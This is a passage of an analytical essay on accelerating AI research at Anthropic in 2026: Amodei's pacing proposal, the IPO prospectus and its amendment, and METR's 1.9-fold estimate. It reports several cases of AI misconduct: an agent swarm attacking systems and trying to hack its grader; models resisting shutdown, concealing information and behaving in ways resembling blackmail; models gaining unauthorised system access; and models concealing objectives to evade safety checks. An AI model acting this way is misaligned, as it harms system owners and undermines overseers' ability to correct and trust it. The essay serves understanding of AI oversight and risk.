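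The delay is harder to defend than the risk assessment. The public learned on 5 November that models from 15 July, 113 days earlier, might have crossed the threshold. At twice the old pace, 113 days is enough for progress that would previously have taken more than seven months. Brinsa argues that, in general, when models help to build their successors, oversight either happens during such a delay or doesn't happen. An early warning is of little use to outsiders if it reaches them a model generation late, even if people inside the company had it all along.

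### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September, four weeks after the August report, Amodei (2026) described the same trend in stronger terms in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" "since roughly this summer", mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Favaro and Clark had used the term more strictly in June, so part of the apparent change came from a looser definition. The rest is compatible with the August estimate, since progress at 1.9 times the normal pace would be drastically faster but still less than a doubling. Still, someone who had read only the public Risk Report would not have expected the chief executive to sound so alarmed a month later.

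Amodei's other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to and had tried to hack the program grading them. Some sacrificed themselves to help the group succeed. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This fear depends on the first concern, because the faster capabilities grow, the less time developers have to correct such behaviour before it becomes catastrophic.

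A few days before the essay came out, the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). 80,000 Hours reports that more than 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the frontier*, a statement calling for an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for managing AI development.

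It also marked a change in Amodei's position. In January he had thought it basically impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* ["Dario Amodei calls for slowing AI development (full text)"]). The new proposal called for pacing rather than a pause. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

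Amodei argued that extra time had become more useful than in 2023, when thousands of people called for a pause. The models of that period could not deceive anyone in a sophisticated way or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show many of the problems that researchers need to solve. Amodei believed that even one or two more years before AI reached critical capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used them well.

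The plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. In that step, Anthropic would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

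In the second step, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

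The only step Anthropic took alone addressed the problem Favaro and Clark had raised in June, that nobody would pause without a way to check on the others. The step did not itself slow anything down. It makes sense as preparation for an agreement, but its value depends on what the evaluators are allowed to tell outsiders. METR was already a month into its work at Anthropic when the essay appeared, and Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information from what METR published. Rival companies deciding whether to slow down would probably want more information than that arrangement guaranteed.

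Puel called it the first time a lab had committed to unilateral measures, but considered them modest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, especially if led by the company that was winning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and telling investors about a $30 trillion market. Karpf's objection is better than the charge that the warning was marketing, because it holds even if Amodei was sincere. A company in first place has the most to lose from slowing down alone, and an agreement holding everyone to the same pace could preserve its lead.

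By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the White House had recommended similar steps for the industry in its Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Amodei. He still thought stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but he now wanted legislation to require risk assessments, testing and audits, put evaluators inside every frontier company, and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

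## 26 October 2026: what the first public prospectus said about AI building AI

Six weeks after Amodei called for slower progress, Anthropic published a prospectus that treated faster AI research as both part of its business plan and a danger to the business. Anthropic (2026) announced the filing on 26 October and said it planned to list its shares on Nasdaq. It had not yet set a price or decided how many shares to sell. It warned on the prospectus's cover that the information was incomplete and might change.

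### Closing the loop as a business plan

Anthropic told investors that its competitive position depends on using Claude to build better versions of Claude, which it calls "closing the loop". In a close reading of the prospectus published two days later, Mowshowitz restated this more bluntly as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

The reasoning is partly commercial. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports Anthropic's acknowledgement that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. Hobart (2026), in *Understanding Anthropic*, observes that people judge an AI company by its best model, or by whichever adequate model is cheapest, so its standing tends to fluctuate. Anthropic had just been through such a fluctuation. Its revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026, to $11.6 billion, but by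 only 45% in the third. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a period when Claude compared poorly with its rivals in quality, after users disliked several new versions and OpenAI released an impressive competitor.

Automated research makes it riskier to fall behind. If two companies start level and one improves its models twice as fast, after twelve months it will be ahead by a year of normal progress. If its better models then speed up its research further, the gap will widen faster in the second year. A company that believes this has a strong reason to automate its research even if it thinks the whole industry is moving too fast. Amodei tried to get out of that position with his September plan.

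It is less clear how much automation the plan requires. Anthropic's June essay used "closing the loop" to mean full autonomy, but the commercial argument applies equally to AI that only speeds up research, because a company benefits from faster releases whether or not people still direct the work. Mowshowitz is probably right that Anthropic was telling investors it aims for recursive self-improvement, but that aim does not show how close Anthropic was to achieving it in October.

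### How faster research could outrun safety work

Anthropic described the dangers of AI building AI near the start of the prospectus's risk factors (pages 26 to 120). *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes two warnings from page 28. The first is that a flaw in current models could pass into the models they help build, "compounding across successive versions of Claude" in ways that are hard to detect or fix. The second is that Anthropic "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development "until after it has occurred". If capabilities then outpaced its safety and security work, Anthropic might be unable to assess the resulting risks adequately.

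In the second warning, Anthropic told investors that it might notice an acceleration only after it had happened. According to the private version of the August Risk Report, Anthropic was by then already unsure whether it had passed its own threshold. Outsiders did not learn how close its estimate was to that threshold until METR published its review in November.

Elsewhere in the risk factors, Anthropic explained why it might fail to notice a problem. Its models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research", according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that misaligned behaviour in this work could undermine the research or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of future models. It also wrote that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including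 by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mills adds that models could do more autonomous work than human reviewers can keep up with.

These problems make one another worse. Faster development leaves less time to find and correct a flaw before training the next model. If the model can also hide the flaw, the tests are less likely to find it, and if the same model helps to write the tests, the company has less reason to trust a clean result. All of this can happen while people are still involved in building the next model, if they rely on the current one for work they no longer check thoroughly.

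Some of Anthropic's warnings described things that had already happened. It wrote that models, "including our own", had tried to resist shutdown, had concealed or manipulated information, and had behaved in ways "resembling blackmail". Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened an individual's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. The incidents are still good evidence that a model can do damage while pursuing a goal its developers gave it.

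### Did Anthropic exaggerate the danger or play it down?

Journalists mostly compared the document with other companies' prospectuses. Mills called its risk factors the wildest in the history of IPOs, and Nolan made nearly the same judgement but qualified it with "perhaps". A chart in a later version of Mills's article gives their length as 69,800 words, compared with 50,400 for the quantum-computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX.

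The content of Anthropic's section is better evidence of how extreme its warnings are than the length. Quantinuum's section was fairly close in length, though few people worry that quantum computers will end humanity. Much of Anthropic's section covers ordinary business problems, such as its reliance on a few large customers and local opposition to data centres, along with an unusual legal fight with the Pentagon. But Anthropic also warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the entire insurance industry could cover.

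Mowshowitz compared the document with Anthropic's other statements and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk briefly and only in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as prosaic, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thinks it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

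The sentence on existential risk, which ABC News prints in full, supports the first part of that criticism. In it, Anthropic says that concerns have been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI "could", without appropriate safeguards, pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. Anthropic does not say there whether it shares those concerns or how likely it thinks the outcome is. Nolan notes that Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

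Anthropic was much more direct about the benefits. In the introduction it wrote, "We believe this abundance of AI will rapidly transform every sector" of the world economy, with a greater impact than electricity or the internet. It stated this as its own belief, but attributed the concern that humanity could end to unnamed people. That was a cautious solution to a problem the lawyers faced, as Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had raised the question in September of how they would handle a risk factor about ending civilisation.

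Mowshowitz's criticism fits the passages on alignment less well. Anthropic wrote that its models had resisted shutdown and that it might become worse at measuring their alignment, neither of which is a routine software defect. On page 186, outside the risk factors, it warned that misaligned systems "could corrupt institutional decision-making or cause large-scale harm" through actions that their users cannot see or understand. However, it often ended such warnings with the effect on its business. After describing how flaws could compound from one Claude to the next, it warned that its ability to deploy useful models "could be adversely affected", a phrase Carpenter mocks as a euphemism.

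Some of this comes from the form, since a risk factor has to present even a catastrophe as a threat to the business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the document contains little about the risks to people other than investors and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. That seems a fairer complaint about disclosure law than about Anthropic, which did describe harms to the public where it could have said less. But the law did not stop Anthropic from stating how likely its leaders think the worst outcomes are. An investor who read all 93 pages would understand what could go wrong but have little idea how worried the chief executive is.

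### The founders' letter

The founders came closer to Amodei's tone in a letter to prospective shareholders. They wrote that anything as powerful as AI "can be used for ill as well as good", and that they had started Anthropic in large part to help the world realise the benefits and avoid the dangers. They added that the company, and ideally the industry, may need to moderate the growth of capabilities.

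It is unusual for a growing company to tell prospective shareholders that it might give up revenue for safety. Anyone who buys shares after reading this will find it harder to complain if Anthropic does so. The disclosure is also the prospectus's clearest link to Amodei's pacing proposal.

Mowshowitz nevertheless concludes from the whole document that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators but will not otherwise slow down unless others do too. The letter leaves that possibility slightly more open, since "ideally" implies that Anthropic might have to act without the others. But saying that it may need to slow down does not commit the company to doing so, and its business plan gives it a strong reason not to.

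### Who could slow the company down

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation makes it easier for directors to defend a costly delay, but it does not specify when they should order one. That decision depends on who chooses the directors, and Anthropic divided this power among several kinds of stock. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes five classes, of which only Class A was for sale.

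| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own (one share) | 50.1% on almost everything stockholders decide | None |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
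| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects a majority of the board | None |

Public shareholders therefore cannot vote to make Anthropic speed up or slow down. Anthropic told them that they generally could not affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". The seven founders each own about 240 million Class A shares, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company (846.8 million shares are about 5%), but the single Class F share gives them a majority of the general vote. Issuing more stock cannot dilute that majority, and the founders will keep it even as they give away the 80% of their shares that each has pledged to donate.

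Founder control is common among technology companies. According to figures Lichtenberg cites, 15 of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The Trust is more unusual. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board, so in principle it could install directors who would insist on a slower pace even if Amodei objected.

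This is less likely in practice because the Trust can act only through the board, which is a slow way to influence a decision about a particular training run. Mowshowitz also points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, so its power is most secure when at least one of those groups agrees with it.

The prospectus lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees should have expertise. In October the Trust had four members and one empty seat. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security. Mowshowitz calls this a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and the trustees' backgrounds support that. Still, trustees do not need to evaluate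 a model themselves if they can get honest advice from people who can. The Trust's power to demand outside reviews of Risk Reports helps them get that advice, provided the reviewers have enough information.

For now, the founders have the most influence over whether Anthropic slows down, especially if they agree. If most of them cannot agree on how to cast the Class F vote, it follows the split among Class A shares. A dispute among the founders about safety could therefore let public shareholders decide any question put to a stockholder vote. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, and Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that.

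Financial commitments may restrict the founders more than votes do. Critics told McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, that being a public company would test Anthropic's promise to put safety ahead of commercial success. Mowshowitz estimates that the company had about $131 billion on hand, which would pay for a considerable delay. But Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion, nearly six times as much. Some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others. Customers can cut their use of Claude relatively quickly. If Anthropic slowed down alone and its customers switched to a better model, it would still owe much of what it had committed to pay for chips.

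## 2 November 2026: the amendment that said the threshold might be met soon

Anthropic filed its first amendment a week after the public S-1. Most of the new material was financial, but the company also rewrote its warning about AI speeding up AI research. It had described a possibility in October, but now wrote that it had already failed to notice a large acceleration and that the acceleration threshold might be close.

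| Subject | 26 October | 2 November |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noticing an acceleration | Anthropic might notice one only afterwards | It had missed one in the past and might do so again |
| The acceleration threshold | No warning that it was close | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it |
| Claude building its successors | "Closing the loop" as a basis for staying competitive | Anthropic did not expect to be able to do this safely without meaningful human supervision |
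| Accounts | To 30 June | To 30 September |
| Total purchase commitments and leases | Left blank | About $895.4 billion |

Rijo found that the governance structure had not changed in substance and that the price range and number of shares were still blank. Revenue in the third quarter was $17.0 billion, 47% more than in the second, but Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations and $5.0 billion of short-term computing power, which "currently costs significantly more" than computing power bought under long contracts.

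The computing bill also matters because a doubling caused only by extra chips would not meet the threshold. Some of those chips presumably served customers, so the $5.0 billion does not show how much more computing power the researchers had. But it does mean that spending on computing, as well as Anthropic's own use of AI, grew quickly in 2026.

### The new wording

IT之家 published a long extract from the new passage, translated into Chinese. In it, Anthropic says that its growing use of AI in research could make its models improve faster than it can develop and test safeguards for them. It adds that it has previously failed to identify a large acceleration in its development as it happened, and may again notice one only afterwards.

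The translated passage is about the speed of development, although IT之家 summarises it as an admission that some models had made leaps in capability without the team noticing. Testing can reveal that a model is unexpectedly capable. But a company that misjudges how fast it is developing models will also misjudge how long it has to prepare for the next ones, even if it has tested every existing model well.

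The sentence about the threshold follows as an example. In the English that Rijo quotes, internal estimates and expectations for future models indicate that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". This is an odd example of noticing something late, since it is a forecast. Perhaps Anthropic meant that it could not wait for finished models to confirm the acceleration. It did not define "imminently", and it declared the threshold met eight days later. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A*, a short article based on TechCrunch's report, points out that Anthropic also did not identify the specific evidence behind the forecast.

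Anthropic added that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold and was still assessing the data. IT之家 reports this more strongly, saying that none of the models had crossed the threshold. "Not designated" describes only Anthropic's formal decision, so it would be true whether the models were well short of the threshold or had passed it before the company finished its analysis. Anthropic probably chose the verb deliberately, because in August it had privately thought it plausible that it was already past a factor of two.

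The Chinese reports also made the statement about human supervision firmer than it was. IT之家 describes a promise to keep people involved for the foreseeable future, and DoNews (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* ("Anthropic: may soon reach the threshold of AI significantly accelerating R&D"), writes that the company had no plans to let Claude build frontier models without supervision. In Hunt's English account, Anthropic "does not anticipate being able to safely use Claude" to design and build successive generations fully autonomously without meaningful human supervision or understanding, if that ever becomes technically possible. This is a prediction about safety, which a company could make sincerely and still go ahead later because it had changed its mind about the danger or because a rival had gone first.

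The prediction is nevertheless hard to reconcile with the business plan that Mowshowitz had found in the October prospectus if "closing the loop" meant full autonomy. Anthropic would then have been telling investors that it did not expect to be able to carry out its plan safely. It seems more likely that the phrase meant only that Claude would do more and more of the research under human direction, which is compatible with the prediction, especially as Anthropic also said it was considering changes to the RSP to keep people in control of frontier development. It gave no date for those changes.

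### Why a company can miss its own acceleration

Faster research shows up in finished models only months later, because researchers first have to build a better method into a training run, wait for the run to finish and test the result. Some improvements become clear only after people have used the model for months. One unusually good model is also weak evidence that research has sped up, because it may be due to luck.

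An example with invented numbers shows how long this can take. A company releases a model every three months, and each model includes only research completed at least three months before its release. Capability has been rising by 10 points a year. On 1 January, AI doubles the pace of the company's research.

| Model released | Score expected at the old pace | Actual score | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
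| 1 January | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 April | 102.5 | 102.5 | 0 |
| 1 July | 105 | 107.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 October | 107.5 | 112.5 | 5 |

The April model provides no evidence, because the research behind it ended on 1 January. The July model scores 2.5 points higher than expected, but if each score has a typical error of 2 points, the difference between two scores has a typical error of almost 3, so the gain could be chance. The company doesn't have reasonable evidence until October. By then its researchers have done in nine months what would have taken 18 at the old pace, and a safety team that planned for the old pace is nine months behind.

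Real accelerations are harder to spot than this one because they build gradually. If the pace rises from 1.5 times normal to twice normal over a year, no single release looks like a break in the trend. More frequent releases would help somewhat but would not shorten the time between doing the research and seeing its effect.

Anthropic also has indicators that respond sooner, often within weeks of a new model's arrival, such as staff surveys, counts of merged code and tests in which Claude speeds up a small training program. But these measure things that might speed up progress, and estimating progress from them requires assumptions about everything else that research depends on. Anthropic therefore had to choose between waiting for reliable evidence and using indirect evidence that was available earlier. It chose the earlier evidence by relying on estimates and expected models. That is sensible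 for an early warning, but it made the warning difficult for outsiders to check, since they could not see the estimates or the models.

Anthropic did not say which acceleration it had missed. It may have been the change that METR described three days later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR estimated progress to be roughly twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with wide uncertainty. If the pace began to rise soon after October 2025, it had been rising for most of a year before Amodei wrote in September that AI was advancing drastically faster, yet he dated the change only to the summer.

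### How much Anthropic was using Claude

Anthropic reportedly also gave new figures for its own use of Claude. Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code, and code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, rose 250-fold between January and September, and since April it had cost more than the company's cash payroll. These figures are second-hand, so they deserve less confidence than the quoted risk factor, and none of them measures the speed of research.

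Claude's share of the code is the least informative figure. If people keep writing the same amount by hand, a rise from 80% to 90% means total output has doubled, because their part has shrunk from a fifth of the total to a tenth. But the share would rise just as much if total output stayed the same and people wrote half as much. The figure shows that Anthropic's engineers have largely stopped typing code, but not whether they get more done.

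The 45-fold rise does measure output, but it counts code rather than what the code achieves. Claude may write longer programs than a person would, or write things nobody would otherwise have bothered to write, such as the 800 fixes in Anthropic's June essay. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in that essay. If it counted the same way both times, output per engineer grew more than fivefold in a few months, but a change in the method or the baseline could explain some of that growth.

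The two coding figures can also be checked against each other. If the average engineer now produces 45 times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes exactly 90% of it, that engineer still writes 4.5 times the 2024 average by hand, which is hard to believe. If engineers write no more by hand than they produced in 2024, Claude's share must be at least 44/45, or about 98%. That is consistent with "over 90%", but it suggests that the true share is far above 90% or that the two figures count different code.

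A large increase in code may speed up research only modestly, because the other steps of research still take time. Even if Claude had made coding 45 times faster, research would be twice as fast only if coding had previously taken about 51% of researchers' time.

The 250-fold growth in usage, the most striking of the four figures, amounts to a doubling every month for eight months. But it measures the resources Anthropic put in, and agents that run in parallel, repeat failed attempts or check one another's work can use a great deal of computing power for a small gain. Because the usage is valued at list prices, switching to a more expensive model also raises the total, even if staff ask for the same work. If few teams were running agents in January, much of the rise reflects wider adoption by staff.

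Compared with METR's estimate, the growth in usage suggests steeply diminishing returns. Usage grew 250-fold, or about eight doublings, while the pace of progress roughly doubled once, over a longer period. The comparison is crude, because not all of the usage was for research and recent work has yet to appear in finished models. If that lag is six months, most of the usage came too late to affect any model METR could measure in October. The company could therefore be getting little from its extra usage, or its progress could be about to speed up a lot more.

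The payroll comparison uses list prices, which overstate what Claude costs Anthropic to run, and cash payroll, which leaves out shares, a large part of pay at AI companies. In a full accounting, Anthropic was probably not spending more on Claude than on people. Still, chips that serve its own staff cannot serve customers at the same time, and in the third quarter Anthropic was short enough of chips to rent more at a premium. Its willingness to give up that capacity is good evidence that its managers believed Claude was useful, though managers can misjudge this, as METR found that developers sometimes do.

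### The law behind the change in wording

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, misstated an important fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence. Anthropic's 22 underwriters therefore had their own reasons to want careful wording.

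A warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as a possibility. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers San Francisco, applied this principle in two cases about large technology companies.

*In re Alphabet* (2021) concerned a software flaw that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users of the social network Google+. Google discovered the flaw in early 2018. Its parent company, Alphabet, said in its next two quarterly reports that there had been no material changes to its risk factors, which already warned that such problems could occur. The court held that shareholders could plausibly claim these reports had misled them.

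Facebook, the defendant in *In re Facebook* (2023), had warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the misuse had not harmed its business by then. The court let the claim proceed because investors could have taken the warning to mean that no such misuse had occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

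In each case the court assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true and decided only whether the lawsuit could continue, so neither ruling found that the company had committed fraud. The shareholders sued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires proof that the company acted knowingly or recklessly. Section 11, which is part of a different law, requires no such proof from people who bought shares in an offering, so a company preparing an offering has even more reason to heed the two decisions.

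Anthropic's October warning had a similar weakness, because a week later the company acknowledged that what it had warned of had already happened. Whether the October version was misleading depends partly on when Anthropic realised this, which it has not said. That version was also still a draft. Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stands when it takes effect, so a company can correct earlier versions, as Anthropic did on 2 November. Anthropic's lawyers may have asked for the change with these cases in mind, but new internal data or a question from SEC staff could also explain it.

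The fact would also have to matter to a reasonable investor. Meeting the threshold triggers few costly obligations under the current RSP, so it is less important financially than it sounds. But an investor could reasonably care about either of two risks that DoNews described. Faster research could lead to new safety restrictions and delay products. DoNews also reported a concern that more efficient research would push down the price of AI, leaving companies like Anthropic with less of the value they create.

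"May imminently meet" is a forecast, which raises a separate issue. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour that normally protects a public company's forecast if it comes with meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong, or if the company did not know it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, where investors have no record of the company's earlier forecasts to judge it by. Anthropic could still rely on an older court doctrine, under which specific warnings can keep a forecast from being misleading, but this gives it less certainty.

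Even without the safe harbour, a company is not liable for every prediction that fails. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong. The opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to know. Companies therefore have good reason to explain the basis for a forecast. Anthropic cited internal estimates and expected future models, but only in general terms. The passage that IT之家 translated leaves out the August estimate of a speed-up just below two, which would have given investors a much better idea of what "imminently" meant.

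## 5 November 2026: METR's measurement of the speed-up at Anthropic

Three days after Anthropic warned that it might soon meet its acceleration threshold, METR published an outside estimate of how much faster the company's models were improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data that investors could not see. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, and how much of any acceleration was due to AI. METR answered both questions, but its answer about AI's role is much harder for outsiders to check.

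### Eleven weeks of access

METR's team did the equivalent of about two and a half people's full-time work between 12 August and 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage. Mowshowitz quotes a longer list from METR, which includes metrics on pretraining (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text) and reinforcement learning (a later stage that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks). METR also saw Anthropic's own analyses of its speed-up and its forecasts for a future model.

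Brinsa singles out the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees as especially useful. These dates let METR place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the ones it sold. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on the scores Anthropic had recorded for them.

METR took no payment for the work. Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which AI companies meter the use of their models, and METR spent most of them on data analysis. METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could turn down requests for data. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that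 a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also reports that METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR's need for future access is probably a bigger threat to its independence than the free tokens, because it can do this kind of study only with a company's permission. But METR does not seem to have simply found what it was looking for. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and he was surprised that they hadn't.

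### How benchmark scores become a growth rate

The main published evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research group Epoch AI designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one number. Any single benchmark is informative for only part of the history of AI, since early models fail almost every question and later ones answer almost all of them correctly. Epoch AI therefore estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark together, from whatever scores are available, using this formula:

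expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

Suppose that a is 0.1 for some benchmark. A model 10 points above its difficulty should score 73%, and models 20, 30 and 40 points above it should score 88%, 95% and 98%. The first 10 points of capability add 23 percentage points to the score, but the last 10 add only 3. When scores are near 100%, a few faulty questions or a different assumption about how difficulty is spread across tasks can therefore change a model's estimated capability a lot. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes its newest models the hardest to place on the scale. Those models also matter most for detecting a recent acceleration.

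To measure acceleration, an analyst can plot models' scores by date, fit one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, and divide the second slope by the first. A ratio of one means no acceleration. METR compared the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user who had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart puts the newer trend at about 29 points a year. With a ratio of 1.9, the older trend would have been about 15 points a year.

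Two lines will usually fit a set of points better than one, even if nothing has changed, so a better fit alone does not prove that progress accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore used cross-validation, fitting each candidate curve to part of the data and checking how well it predicted the rest. Three of its four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. Reasoning models had made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several other accelerating curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. METR faced the same difficulty with a single company's models.

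### What 1.9 means, and how firm it is

METR's main estimate is that Anthropic's AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This ratio compares rates of improvement, not levels of capability, so a year now brings about 23 months of progress at the old pace, and the three months between two releases bring almost six.

| Ratio | Where it comes from | One year of progress, in months at the old pace |
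| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 | Lowest result under METR's other analysis choices | 13 |
| 1.3 | Low figure that would not have surprised METR | 16 |
| 1.4 | Result with models from all developers | 17 |
| 1.5 | Bottom of the 95% interval | 18 |
| 1.9 | Main estimate | 23 |
| 2.8 | Top of the 95% interval | 34 |
| 2.9 | Highest result under METR's other analysis choices | 35 |
| 3 | High figure that would not have surprised METR | 36 |

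Brinsa explains that the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone are therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but poor evidence of whether the acceleration was modest or nearly threefold.

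METR divides the recent slope by the older one, so its estimate depends as much on the older period as on the recent one. If Anthropic's normal pace was 19 points a year and progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, the recent 29 points a year would be only a 1.5-fold acceleration. METR listed an unusually slow historical rate among the reasons its estimate might be too high.

Anthropic's models may also have made one large jump and then gone on improving at the old pace. A company that normally gains 15 points a year and makes a one-off jump of 14 will gain 29 that year, as if it had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but only 15 the next. Mowshowitz says this was a defensible reading of the public models, with the jump at Claude Mythos, but that the unreleased models rule it out. Including them raised the estimate to 1.9, from the roughly 1.7 Anthropic had given in the documentation for a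 recent Haiku model.

The unreleased models make a single jump less likely, but there could still have been both a jump and a faster pace. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one matches the data quite well. Two of the unreleased entries also share dates with public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. If that is right, the two entries add less independent evidence than two separate models would, since a lucky training run would raise the scores of both versions.

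The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the gap between 1.4 and 1.9. Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, which would make the recent acceleration look too large and put the true figure closer to 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores exaggerate what their models can do and 1.9 would be the better estimate for Anthropic.

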